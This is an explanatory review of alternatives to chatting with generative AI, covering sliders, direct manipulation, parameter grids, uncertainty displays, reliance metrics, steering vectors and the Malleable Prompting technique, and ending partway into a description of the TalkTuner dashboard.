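# Sliders, direct manipulation and visible uncertainty as alternatives to chatting with AI

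## What the alternatives to chat are and how they are judged

Most people who use generative AI do so through chat, typing a request in ordinary language, reading the reply and typing again. Designers have built many other ways to steer an AI system and check its output. Some use sliders or menus. Others show dozens of possible outputs side by side, or show how likely an answer is to be wrong. Most of these ideas are older than chatbots. Experiments testing whether they serve people better than typing have had mixed results.

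### One email, two interfaces

Someone who asks a language model to draft an email to a colleague might find the draft cold. In a chat interface, they type "make it friendlier", and the new draft has three exclamation marks and a line hoping the colleague is having an amazing week. They then type "a bit less friendly", but "a bit" doesn't specify an amount, so the third draft may be almost as cold as the first. It may also drop a sentence they liked, because the model has rewritten the whole email.

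*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype in which the user types the same request, then selects the word "friendly" and turns it into a slider with seven positions. They move it up two notches, press a button and read the new draft. If it is too gushing, they move the slider down one. Clicking on the slider colours words in the draft green if the setting made them more likely and red if it made them less likely.

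The slider works on the way a language model writes, which is one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the request and the text so far. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Zhang and colleagues run this computation twice at each step, once with "friendly" in the request and once without. The gap between the two results measures how far the word pushes each token up or down, and the slider multiplies the gap by a number, λ:

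log p(token, slider at λ) = log p(token without "friendly") + λ × [log p(token with "friendly") − log p(token without "friendly")]

The slider runs from λ = 0 to λ = 3 in steps of 0.5. At 0 the word has no effect, and at 1 it has the same effect as typing it normally. Suppose "Thanks" has a probability of 10% without "friendly" and 20% with it. Adding "friendly" doubles the probability, so λ = 2 doubles it twice, to 40%. A stiff word that "friendly" cuts from 10% to 5% falls to 2.5% at λ = 2. The software then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one.

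Researchers use "steering" to mean changing a model's output by altering its token probabilities or internal activity, without retraining it. Many sliders work more simply, by inserting a line such as "formality: 2/7" into the prompt, but they can look identical on screen to sliders that steer the model.

### The families of interface

Direct manipulation means acting on a visible object by pointing, dragging or setting a control, with an immediate result that the user can reverse. Shneiderman's favourite example in *Direct Manipulation* (1983) is driving. A driver turns the wheel and sees the car turn. It would be awkward to steer by typing LEFT 30 DEGREES and then a second command to find out where the car had gone.

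Shneiderman's principles require a continuous view of the "object of interest", but *Instrumental Interaction* (2024), a handbook chapter, points out that neither Shneiderman nor the other key publications defined that phrase. This hardly matters for a spreadsheet, but with an AI-written email, the object could be the email, the request behind it or the model's settings. The friendliness slider changes the request, and the user then waits for a whole new draft, so on a strict reading it is not quite direct manipulation.

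Sliders are one type of on-screen control, or widget. Zhang and colleagues match the widget to the kind of choice: a slider for a matter of degree such as tone, a number stepper for the number of paragraphs, a menu for the intended audience, and a switch for whether to include a table.

A system with several such settings has a parameter space, which is the set of all their combinations. Each combination gives an output, and an interface can show several of these outputs at once. *Visual Parameter Space Analysis* (Sedlmair, Heinzl and colleagues, 2014) describes a method for simulation models that involves varying the inputs systematically, generating an output for each combination and looking at how inputs and outputs relate. For the email, five levels of friendliness and five lengths would make a grid of 25 drafts, and the user could look through them and choose one.

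What-if tools are for inspecting a model more than for steering it. The user changes an input and sees how the prediction changes. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) presents an open-source application of this sort for people who build machine-learning systems. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), people deciding on loans could use a what-if tool to edit details such as an applicant's income and see whether the model still rated the applicant creditworthy. They also had a counterfactual tool, which finds the smallest change to the applicant's profile that would flip the prediction.

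In a rule editor, the user writes conditions that decide what the system does. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) describes one for filtering online comments. Each rule covers a category of text the user does not want to see, and the filter removes any comment that matches at least one rule.

A structured query form lets people build a question from fixed fields, values and operators. A library catalogue with boxes for author and year is one example. Shneiderman admired an early database system, Query-by-Example, in which users filled in the columns of an on-screen table with examples of the results they wanted. He wrote that many non-programmers could learn the basics within half an hour.

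Uncertainty displays show how likely an output, or part of it, is to be wrong, for example with a percentage beside a diagnosis or shading under a doubtful sentence. A display is only as useful as its calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the system is right. In a well-calibrated system, about 80 of every 100 answers marked "80%" are correct.

Nearly all real systems combine these kinds of interface. The friendliness slider, for example, begins as a typed word. In the loan study by He and colleagues, people using the basic "conversational" interface mostly clicked buttons and chose from menus, and only the version built on a language model let people type freely. A study's label for an interface therefore doesn't reliably describe what its participants did.

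Colazzo (2026), in *Beyond the Conversational Paradigm*, treats conversational and graphical interfaces as two ends of a range and argues that no point on it is best for everyone. An interface that relies heavily on direct manipulation may suit specialised work. Plain chat is easier to start with, so it may suit novices and open-ended exploration. Colazzo also proposes that graphical controls give people a stronger sense of agency. The paper is a plan for doctoral research, and these ideas are still to be tested.

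### The two gulfs

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) gives the usual explanation of why a slider might help. It describes two gulfs that a user has to cross. The gulf of execution lies between what the user wants and the actions the interface allows. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the system shows and what the user needs in order to judge the result.

Their example of the second is a water tank. An operator wants to control how fast the level rises, but the meter shows only the current level, so the operator has to watch it for a while and work out the rate in their head. The meter provides the necessary information in the wrong form, and displaying the rate directly removes the arithmetic.

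Zhang and colleagues find both gulfs in chat. The gulf of execution appears because users often don't know exactly what they want at first, and when they do, they can only express how much of it they want with phrases like "not that concise". The gulf of evaluation appears as drafts pile up in a long scroll, which makes it hard to tell which instruction caused which change.

Hutchins and colleagues point out that narrowing a gulf by fitting an interface more closely to one task limits what it can do outside that task. The user can't use a friendliness slider to tell the colleague that the meeting has moved to Thursday. Hutchins and colleagues also warn that practice can make a clumsy interface feel direct, even though the gulf is as wide as before. They quote an expert user of the text editor vi who thinks "delete that word" while their fingers type "dw", and who cannot imagine anything more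 direct. This effect matters for experiments. In the user study by Zhang and colleagues, all 12 participants used chatbots for writing or editing every day, so chat had the advantage of practice from the start.

### What studies measure

Speed can be measured with a stopwatch, but accuracy is harder to measure when the task is writing, because there is no single correct email. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave participants a finished target text and asked them to reproduce it by prompting alone. A rater then checked whether the result reflected each of four preferences, such as a formal tone. This method allows two interfaces to be compared, although people with a real email to write seldom have a finished version to work from.

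Workload is the effort a task demands. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate factors such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration. A lower workload is not always better. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice and found that "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept an answer, was one of the methods that helped them use the advice well.

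Researchers can measure understanding by asking people whether they understand the system or by testing them. A study by He and colleagues did both. Participants rated their own grasp of the loan model and named the three features that mattered most to their decisions, which the researchers compared with a computed ranking of what had mattered to the model. Self-ratings are easier to collect but are a weaker measure, since people can wrongly believe they understand something.

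Trust is similarly distinct from reliance. Trust is an attitude, measured with questionnaires, while reliance is behaviour, measured by how far a person's decisions follow the system's output. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that the advice is the best option available. Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not show whether people rely on AI when they should.

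To measure that, Schemmer and colleagues have each person answer a question alone, see the AI's advice and then answer again. They set aside the cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell there whom the person followed. Suppose that someone disagrees with the AI in seven cases:

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Name | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
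| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | 2 |

Relative AI reliance measures how often the person switches to the right answer when they were at first wrong and the AI was right. Here it is 3 out of 4 cases, or 75%. Relative self-reliance measures how often the person keeps their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Here it is 1 out of 3, or 33%. A person with perfect judgement would score 100% on both.

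This person over-relies. They end up right in four of the seven cases, the same score they would have had by following the AI every time. A simpler and common measure, the switch fraction, is the share of disagreements in which they adopted the AI's answer, here five out of seven, whether or not the switch was a good one. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applies the same pair of measures to advice from language models and adds a ratio: how often people follow right advice, divided by how often they follow wrong advice. A ratio of 1 would mean that a person could not tell good advice from bad, and this person's ratio is 75% over 67%, or about 1.1.

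These scores depend on how often the AI errs in the test, which researchers choose. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of a model that was 86% accurate. They picked test reviews on which the model was right only half the time and did not tell participants how accurate it was. Following an adviser that is right 86% of the time is reasonable, so a low self-reliance score in such a study shows that people fail to catch the errors selected for the test, not how often AI misleads them in daily life.

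### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory such as the two gulfs can explain why an interface might help and suggest where it will fail, but it can't predict how much the interface will help. Hutchins and colleagues admit that they know of no way to measure the trade-offs they describe. A technical test, which needs no users, checks whether moving the friendliness slider makes the text friendlier by the expected amount. A slider can pass this test and still confuse the people who use it.

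Experiments with people can show that the interface caused a difference, at least for those people and that task. The participants are usually novices, as they were in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Seven of the studies used a simulated AI. Ratings collected afterwards record how the interface felt to use, which matters because people abandon tools they dislike. Field observation shows what people keep using when nobody is paying them to, but it seldom shows why, because in a released product the effect of the interface is hard to separate from the effects of the model, the price and users' habits.

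Experiments also differ in how many interfaces each participant uses. In a within-subjects design, each participant uses all of them. Zhang and colleagues used this design and varied the order, so that neither interface always came second, when people had had more practice. Each person serves as their own comparison, so a group this small can be enough to detect a difference. But what people learn on one interface carries over to the next, and they can often guess which one the researchers built.

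In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one version, so seeing one version can't affect their response to another. But some groups will happen to contain sharper or more trusting people than others, and averaging out those differences takes far more participants. A study by He and colleagues, for example, split 306 people across five conditions, about 61 in each.

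## The arguments for and against replacing chat

When Shneiderman named direct manipulation in 1983, the alternative was the command line, where users typed terse instructions in a language that programmers had invented. Critics of chatbots now use many of the same arguments against typing in ordinary English, though some apply better than others.

### Why manipulation feels direct

Three of Shneiderman's four principles define direct manipulation: a visible object, physical actions, and immediate, reversible results. The fourth is that beginners can do something useful with a few commands and learn the rest in layers. He expected novices to learn such systems from a short demonstration and occasional users to remember how to use them. He also expected people to feel less anxious, because they could see a mistake and undo it.

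Shneiderman's explanation separates two kinds of knowledge. Semantic knowledge covers what people want to do, such as moving a sentence to another paragraph, and is much the same in every text editor. Syntactic knowledge covers which keys to press, and is arbitrary and easy to forget. Shneiderman used half a dozen editors in a week and complained that "K" kept a file in one and killed it in another. Direct manipulation removes most of the syntax, so users can think about the document.

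A chatbot has almost no syntax to remember, so this part of the argument doesn't count against it, but the points about visibility and reversibility do. A request for a friendlier email can change sentences the user wanted to keep, and typing "undo that" may produce a new version rather than restore the old one.

Shneiderman's evidence was mostly users' enthusiasm, plus a dissertation which found that full-screen editors took half as long to use as editors that showed one line at a time. He also reported contrary evidence from a series of studies, in which people who had a detailed flowchart of a program understood and corrected it no better than people who had only the code. He warned that pictures can mislead, take up too much of the screen, or use symbols that are as hard to learn as words.

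Hutchins and colleagues thought that narrowing the two gulfs explained only part of the appeal of direct manipulation. The rest was "direct engagement", the feeling of acting on the objects themselves. In an interface modelled on conversation, the user describes what they want to an intermediary, which acts out of sight. In a "model world", the objects are on the screen and respond when the user acts on them. This requires that the user can act on whatever the system displays, so if it lists files, the user should be able to drag one straight from the list. A chat transcript, like a spoken conversation, lets people refer to an earlier remark but not change it directly, so a user who wants to change one paragraph of a draft has to describe which one.

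Hutchins and colleagues also argued that directness depends on the task. To play middle C, a pianist presses one key, while a violinist has to place a finger precisely and draw the bow. But the violin is more direct for vibrato, because a pianist doesn't touch the strings. By the same reasoning, chat may be the most direct way to get a passable email but a poor way to adjust its warmth.

### What language models add to the case

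*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam et al., 2024) argues that the two gulfs leave out an earlier difficulty. Before people can write a prompt, they have to imagine what they want, and they may not know what the task should be, how to instruct the model, or what to expect back. Someone who needs a wedding speech may not know whether they want a funny one until they have read a funny one. This is a good argument for showing several drafts early and a weaker one for sliders, although a slider labelled "formality" at least reminds people that they can choose the level of formality. Chat can help too, since users can react to a first draft and answer the model's questions.

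Even people who know what they want may struggle to write it down. Nielsen, in *Navigating the Web with Text vs. GUI Browsers*, calls this the "articulation barrier" and claims that most ordinary users can't write prompts in prose. The article gives no data on how well people write prompts. Nielsen's own reported errors came from forgetting dashes and colons in the image generator Midjourney, which is a syntax problem, like Shneiderman's "K".

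Nielsen relies more on history. After two years of text-only browsing, the web had 26 sites. Another 11,550 appeared in the first two years of graphical browsers, and Nielsen concluded that AI would need graphical controls to succeed broadly. Chatbots have since reached an enormous number of people without them. So text-only chat doesn't keep people out, but they may still be getting worse results than they would with better controls.

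*The Keyhole Effect* (Reddy, 2026) argues that chat can hide restrictions that still apply to a data analysis. The name comes from 1980s research on control-room displays, which showed operators only a small part of a large system at a time. Suppose an analyst tells a chatbot to look only at sales in Europe. Ten messages later the restriction still applies, but it has scrolled off the screen, and the analyst may mistake a European figure for a worldwide one.

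Reddy expresses the problem as a formula:

overload = max(0, m − v − W)

Here m is the number of things the analyst must track, such as filters, charts and competing explanations, v is the number visible on screen, and W is the capacity of working memory, which Reddy puts at about four. If an analysis involves eight items and the chat shows one, the overload is 8 − 1 − 4 = 3. A sidebar that keeps the active filters on screen might raise v to four, reducing the overload to zero.

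These numbers are illustrative, and Reddy says the paper is mainly theoretical. Its estimate that 50 operations take about eight minutes by chat and one minute by clicking comes from models of typing and pointing speed, not from timing anyone at work. The estimate also assumes that the right checkbox already exists. Reddy also suggests that typing a description of a chart may worsen a person's memory of it. Reddy bases this on a well-replicated finding that people who describe a face become worse at recognising it, and admits that applying the finding to charts is an extrapolation.

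Reddy also discusses a counterexample, StatZ, a conversational agent that guides people through statistics. It had strong advantages in speed and accuracy over established graphical packages, particularly for novices. Reddy explains this by saying that the agent's guidance raises "effective v". But v was supposed to count what is visible, and if a conversation can raise it without showing anything more, the formula can be made to fit any result. Reddy's practical advice is more convincing than the formula, and it doesn't require giving up chat, because a sidebar of active filters can sit beside a chat window.

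### The argument from false authority

*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest case against chatbots. Much of it concerns jobs, energy use and the concentration of economic power. On interfaces, it first argues that a search engine lists sources that may disagree, while a chatbot usually gives one answer and doesn't show which views it has left out.

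The conversational form discourages people from disputing the answer. They bring habits from cooperative conversation and treat the reply as if it came from a competent speaker, even when they know it came from a machine. Links to sources can make this worse by making the answer look as if someone has already checked it. Over time, people who rely on such answers get less practice at framing problems and weighing evidence.

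Ghosh and colleagues propose alternatives to chat such as sliders, simulations, rule editors, visual parameter spaces and structured query forms. They say these would let people explore how inputs change outputs, inspect uncertainty and develop an intuitive understanding of the system, without chat's misleading social cues.

They support the diagnosis with many citations, but some of the evidence is about models rather than chat. To show that chatbots narrow people's choices, they cite a study that asked many different language models for a metaphor for time, and all of them gave one of the same two answers. That narrowness comes from the models, so adding a slider would not produce a third metaphor. For the social effect, they cite research going back to 1994 showing that people apply social norms to computers. This makes it plausible that chat gives answers false authority, but they describe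 no experiment comparing how many people believe the same answer when it is presented as chat and in another form. They acknowledge that the long-term effects on thinking and expertise still need study.

They cite no study showing that any of the proposed interfaces has the promised benefits, and they call for research to evaluate them. They describe Anthropic's Claude Design, in which users edit a generated canvas directly, and Google's NotebookLM as steps in the right direction. They praise NotebookLM for organising its answers around the user's own documents with citations in the text, although this is somewhat at odds with their warning about links to sources.

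In their appendix, the authors use their own judgement to rate five types of AI system on nine kinds of harm. Chatbots built on language models get the worst rating on all nine, but language models without a chat interface also get the worst rating for false information, loss of skill and the difficulty of challenging an output. Going by these ratings, replacing the chat window while keeping the same model would not reduce errors, but it would reduce four of the nine harms: the loss of users' agency, social harms, damage to jobs and the economy, and the concentration of power.

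Another problem with the claim about uncertainty is that moving a slider shows how the output depends on a setting, not how likely the output is to be wrong. A model that gets the date of a treaty wrong may give the same wrong date at every setting of a formality slider. Showing the risk of error requires an uncertainty display, which a designer could just as well add to a chat reply. Ghosh and colleagues themselves suggest improving chatbots by having them offer several perspectives. They want ordinary language to remain available, but not as the only way to use AI.

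### What pointing does badly

A user can ask for "all files older than May" to be deleted in a few words, but someone who can only point has to find and select every file. According to *The Role Of Natural Language In A Multimodal Interface* (Cohen, 1992), direct manipulation gives little help with identifying objects that are off the screen, specifying relations in time, working with large sets, or using the context of the interaction. Cohen considers these the strengths of language.

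Hutchins and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They thought a written script was usually better for repetitive work. They also thought direct manipulation has trouble with variables and with distinguishing an object from its class, and that it makes precision depend on the user's hand. They warned that designers who give up conversation also give up descriptions, which can be very powerful.

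Conditions and future actions are even harder to express through direct manipulation. A user giving the instruction "If the client hasn't replied by Friday, send a reminder" can't point at the reply, because it may never exist. Older programs such as Emacs and WordPerfect let users record a series of actions and replay it, but they relied on textual programming languages for more complicated logic.

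These objections are strongest against sliders and visual maps. A query form with a date field can find the files older than May, and a rule editor can schedule the reminder. Both let users describe what they want, as language does, but with a fixed vocabulary. They fail when the designer didn't foresee the request, such as a search for "the files I was working on when the printer broke".

This is the best argument for keeping a text box. Designers can partly answer it by creating controls on demand. Zhang and colleagues let users type a prompt and then turn a word in it into a slider, and Reddy proposes that a model build a whole dashboard in response to a typed question.

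A natural-language interface also takes little effort to learn. *Natural Language as an Interface Style*, a survey from the 1990s, points out that people already know the vocabulary and structure of their language and can carry them from one application to another. It also names two obstacles: language is ambiguous, and understanding it takes a great deal of knowledge about the world. Language models have largely overcome the second, but a request like "a bit less friendly" is still vague. Unlike a menu, an empty text box also doesn't show what the system can do.

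Ghosh and colleagues accept that conversation helps some disabled people, language learners and others who face barriers to ordinary computing. A person who can't see a slider or hold a mouse steady may be able to dictate a request and listen to the reply. But buttons may be easier for someone who finds it hard to compose sentences.

Cohen wanted designers to combine language with direct manipulation. *Integrated Interfaces For Decision-Support With Simulation* (Cohen, 1991) argued that graphical interfaces for simulations required managers to know too much. Cohen's alternative was Shoptalk, a prototype for running a factory. Its users described objects and times in words, and used direct manipulation where language is weak, such as settling what "it" refers to.

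*The Efficiency of Multimodal Interaction for a Map-based Task*, a later paper by Cohen, McGee and Clow, tested another combination, pen and voice, against a standard graphical interface. Four military personnel placed units on a map with each, and were on average more than three times as fast with pen and voice. The sample was tiny, and the result provides little evidence about typing alone, since the pen let people point.

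### Manipulation or delegation

Both sides so far assume that a person supervises each step. In *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory and Ben Shneiderman debated whether a person should. Maes defended software agents, which act for a user without waiting for every command. She thought people faced too much information and too many tasks to handle everything by hand, so they would have to delegate some of the work to programs that learned their habits.

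Shneiderman wanted predictable interfaces that left the user in full control. According to the press release from CHI 97 (1997), the conference that hosted the debate, his side held that although agents work autonomously, most people want control and a sense of accomplishment, which direct manipulation provides best.

Krishna, in slides for a university course, asks whether the two positions really conflict. An agent's owner still needs a way to instruct it and check its work, and direct manipulation can provide that. Horvitz responded to the debate in a similar way, offering principles for combining automation with direct manipulation and illustrating them with a scheduling system called Lookout.

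Today's agents make Maes's case stronger, because they can complete much longer tasks than the software of 1997. Reorganising a company's files may take an agent hundreds of actions, and having a person approve each one would defeat the purpose of delegating the job. Shneiderman's principles can still apply to the job as a whole. The owner could edit the plan before the agent starts, block its access to certain folders, and afterwards review a list of changes with an undo button beside each. The principles matter most for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a payment.

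Delegation therefore both helps and hurts the case for chat. Language is well suited to assigning a complicated job, but a long written account of what the agent did is a poor way to check the work, for the reasons Reddy gives.

### Predictions that experiments can test

Reddy states the predictions about long analyses and comparisons as formal hypotheses. The others follow from the arguments above.

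| Situation | Critics of chat expect | Defenders of chat expect |
|---|---|---|
| Long analysis with several filters | Chat alone raises workload and leads to more conclusions based on forgotten filters | Guided chat does as well or better, especially for novices |
| Comparing alternatives | People who see them side by side miss fewer differences and cling less to the first explanation | Chat keeps up if the model points out the differences |
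| Adjusting tone or length | Sliders get closer to the target in fewer attempts | The advantage disappears when a request needs a control that isn't there |
| Large sets, conditions and future actions | Forms and rule editors do as well as language when their fields fit the task | Language is faster, and its lead grows with the size of the set |
| First use of a system | Visible controls help people discover what it can do | People start faster in chat because they have less to learn |
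| Judging a wrong answer | People accept it more often when it comes as conversation | People accept it as often in any format |

The prediction about wrong answers is the easiest to test badly. An experiment that compares a general chatbot with a specialised tool changes both the model and the interface, so it can't show which one misled people. A fair test would give two groups the same answers, including the same errors, and vary only whether the answers appeared as a conversation.

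## Technical tests of whether a slider does what its label says

A slider should change the text by about the amount the user chose, and it should leave everything else alone.

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measures two errors in how a model rewrites text, miscalibration and side effects, both of which are zero for a perfect rewrite. It scores each text from 0 to 1 on qualities such as reading difficulty and formality, and treats the scores as coordinates. Suppose a user wants a text to be 0.4 harder to read and no more formal, and the model makes it 0.3 harder and 0.3 more formal. The change in difficulty is 0.1 short of the 0.4 requested, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The text moved √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42 in total, including the unrequested 0.3 in formality, so the score for side effects is 0.3/0.42, or about 0.71.

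### Writing the setting into the prompt

The easiest way to build a slider is to turn its position into words, such as "formality: 2/7", and add them to the prompt. This works with any chatbot, even one whose internals the designer can't see. But the model may not treat 4/7 as halfway.

Chang and colleagues tested prompts that used "slightly" and "much" instead of numbers. They had models rewrite 64 texts in 32 ways each and scored the results with fixed formulas rather than an AI judge. Llama-3.3-70B had the fewest side effects, but its median side-effect score was still 0.718, about as bad as the example above. Larger models came closer to the requested amount, but their side effects were nearly as large. When the models made a text harder to read, they tended to make it more formal too, probably because difficult writing usually is formal. Llama-3.3-70B's median distance from the target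 was 0.535 on requests that went against this link, such as "harder to read but less formal", and 0.404 on requests that went with it.

Better prompts brought the amount of change closer to the target, but side effects stayed severe. On a smaller Llama model, adding specific instructions and dropping the warning to change nothing else cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Generating many drafts and keeping the best one reduced both errors, but took up to 128 drafts per request. Chang and colleagues also trained the small model to hit its targets on two qualities, which cut its average distance from the target from 0.300 to 0.119 but did not reduce side effects. One reason may be that the untrained model had returned the text unchanged in 13% of cases, which is useless but has no side effects. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

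### Moving through an image model's latent space

Sliders for images have a longer history. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is an older kind of image generator that turns a list of numbers into a picture. The set of all such lists is its latent space. In StyleGAN2, a GAN that can produce realistic faces, each list has 512 numbers. Giving each number its own slider would be useless, because no single number corresponds to anything a person would want to change.

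Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, found better directions with principal component analysis. They generated many lists and computed the direction in which the lists varied most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on. Each direction becomes a slider that sets a number x:

new list = old list + x × direction

On faces, the first few directions produced large changes, such as turning the head. Later ones controlled details such as hair colour. The method needs no labelled photographs, but someone has to name each direction by dragging its slider and looking at what changes.

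That label can easily omit some of what the control changes. The second direction for faces turned the head and changed the person's apparent gender at the same time. Designers call such a control entangled. Härkönen and colleagues partly separated the two effects by applying the direction only to the first three layers of the network, which gave a purer rotation. Even with this treatment, making a car sportier also put it on an open road, and turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. The researchers suspect that the training photographs caused these links, since advertisers like to photograph sports cars on open roads.

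Some sliders also failed on certain pictures. The "wrinkles" slider aged adults but did almost nothing to a child's face. A user who tried it only on children would conclude that it was broken.

*Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization* (Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan, 2023) confirmed that these edits can be highly entangled, and got cleaner ones from independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently of one another. Extreme settings are a separate problem because they eventually produce visual flaws, so *GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022) limited how far its sliders could go.

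### Adding a steering vector to a language model

Language models have a similar internal space. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a direction in that space, and a slider can control how much of it the software adds:

new activations = old activations + α × steering vector

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, describe a simple way to make a vector for a character trait, known as a persona vector. For empathy, they used an AI model to help write five pairs of instructions, with one instruction in each pair calling for compassion and the other for detachment. A small Llama model then answered 40 questions under every instruction, giving 400 replies. A second AI model checked that each reply showed the intended trait. To get the vector, the researchers subtracted the average activations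 for the detached replies from the average for the compassionate ones.

This takes little work compared with retraining a model, but someone has to do it for every trait, and the designer needs access to the model's activations, so a user can't create a new slider just by typing a trait such as "wistful".

Pushing α too far turns the text into nonsense. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) therefore capped each slider before perplexity, a standard measure of how unnatural the text is, had risen by 50% or scores on standard benchmarks had fallen by 25%. Within those limits, each of the three traits they plotted rose steadily with α. This is encouraging, but the model was responding to personality-test statements such as "I am the life of the party" in at most 20 tokens, so the result is only weak evidence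 about whether an email would stay coherent for five paragraphs. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a nearly linear response and mostly fluent text up to roughly the best setting for each trait.

Using several sliders at once is harder. Hoppe and colleagues report that when they applied several independently derived vectors, the model became incoherent before its personality had changed much. They had derived each vector from the activations of an unsteered model, so once the first vector had shifted those activations, the second no longer pointed in quite the right direction. They solved this by deriving the vectors in sequence, each new one partly from activations that the earlier ones had already shifted. They could then produce a character that was extraverted, disagreeable and neurotic at once.

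These results don't show that steering vectors are better than prompts. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two small Gemma models, using up to 500 concepts. It measured how clearly each concept appeared in the output and how each method affected fluency, general ability and safety. The main baseline was a short prompt written by a language model. No method that altered activations expressed the concept more clearly than this prompt without also causing more side effects overall. Increasing the strength generally made both the concept and the side effects more pronounced.

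But as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, a prompt has no built-in way to adjust its strength by degrees. Ideally, a designer would keep the prompt and add a control for its strength.

### Changing token probabilities

Zhang and colleagues built that dial into the friendliness slider described earlier, using a technique they call Malleable Prompting. The slider setting, λ, sets how many times the software applies the effect of the word "friendly" to each token's probability.

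Suppose an email can open in only three ways. Without "friendly", the model gives "Hello" a probability of 0.60, "Hey" 0.30 and "Dear" 0.10. With it, the probabilities are 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05.

The word halves the probability of "Hello", so at λ = 2 two halvings take it from 0.60 to 0.15. "Dear" falls from 0.10 to 0.025 in the same way. "Friendly" multiplies the probability of "Hey" by 0.65/0.30, or about 2.17, and doing so twice takes it from 0.30 to about 1.41. These numbers add up to about 1.58, and dividing each of them by that total gives the row for λ = 2:

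| λ | Hello | Hey | Dear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.97 | less than 0.01 |

Equal movements of the slider don't have equal effects. The first full step adds 0.35 to the probability of "Hey", and the third adds only 0.08, because there is little left to add.

With several sliders, the software computes a separate gap for each word, multiplies each gap by its own λ, and adds the results. Each gap comes from the bare task plus one word, so a user who sets both "friendly" and "formal" gets the sum of two separate effects, and the model never computes what it would write if asked for both. A switch works like a slider with only the settings 0 and 1. Menus and number steppers replace words in the prompt.

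The method needs no training or prepared examples, so almost any word can become a slider. But each token requires one run of the model for each slider or switch, plus two more, so a prompt with two sliders takes four runs per token instead of one. The software can do these runs in parallel. The designer also needs access to the model's token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters that is far weaker than today's leading chatbots.

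One test compared Malleable Prompting with numeric prompts such as "formality: 2/7" on 100 writing tasks and 35 qualities, with up to three qualities set at once. An AI judge, GPT-5-mini, rated the strength of each quality from 1 to 7. A slope of 1 would mean that each step up the scale raised the rating by one point. The average slope was 0.61 for Malleable Prompting and 0.32 for numeric prompts. A different AI judge gave similar slopes of 0.58 and 0.31. With three qualities set at once, the slope for Malleable Prompting was only 0.43.

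Three of the researchers rated 126 of the texts to check GPT-5-mini's ratings. Their agreement with it was moderate, at 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averages over thousands of texts can still be reliable when individual ratings are noisy, but the rating of any single text would be unreliable.

A bigger problem is that the test covered a different range from the finished slider, with seven levels from λ = −10 to λ = 10 in steps of about 3.33. The effect levelled off at around 3.33, and negative values were hard to interpret, so the researchers gave the finished slider a range of 0 to 3. Only one of the seven tested settings, λ = 0, is in that range. The slope of 0.61 therefore shows that the method can produce a wide range of intensities, but not that the half-steps between 0 and 3 are evenly spaced. The published sample texts do change gradually. One announcement begins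 "Join us for Campus Sustainability Day" when "enthusiastic" is at 0, and "Get ready to celebrate, connect, and make a difference" when it is at 3.

Malleable Prompting had a steeper slope than numeric prompts for 30 of the 35 qualities, but a shallower one for "friendly" (0.10 against 0.34), "agreeable", "generous" and "warmth". Perhaps a chatbot trained to be pleasant has little room to become more so. Whatever the reason, a friendliness slider for this model would have had more effect if it had written the number into the prompt.

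The researchers also tested the coloured highlights. The software scores each token in a draft by dividing its probability at the current setting by its probability with that slider at zero. In the example, "Hey" at λ = 2 scores 0.89/0.30, or about 3. Tokens scoring above 1.1 turn green and those below 0.9 turn red. The researchers then changed the slider and recomputed the probabilities of the same tokens. The highlights predicted the direction of the change 81.4% of the time, compared with 67.2% for tokens whose scores were too close to 1 to be coloured.

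Predictions can fail because tokens compete. As the slider goes up, a mildly friendly word may become more likely at first, then less likely as a gushing one replaces it. Green highlights were right 85.1% of the time but red ones only 58.1%, so users have little reason to rely on the red. The test also kept the draft fixed, but a user who moves the slider gets a new draft, which may not contain the highlighted word.

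### Reading and changing a chatbot's guesses about its user

Some controls let users change what a model has inferred about them. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, which puts a panel beside a chat window. The panel shows the chatbot's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a percentage for each. Users can click an arrow to set an estimate, for example to 100% male, and get a new answer.

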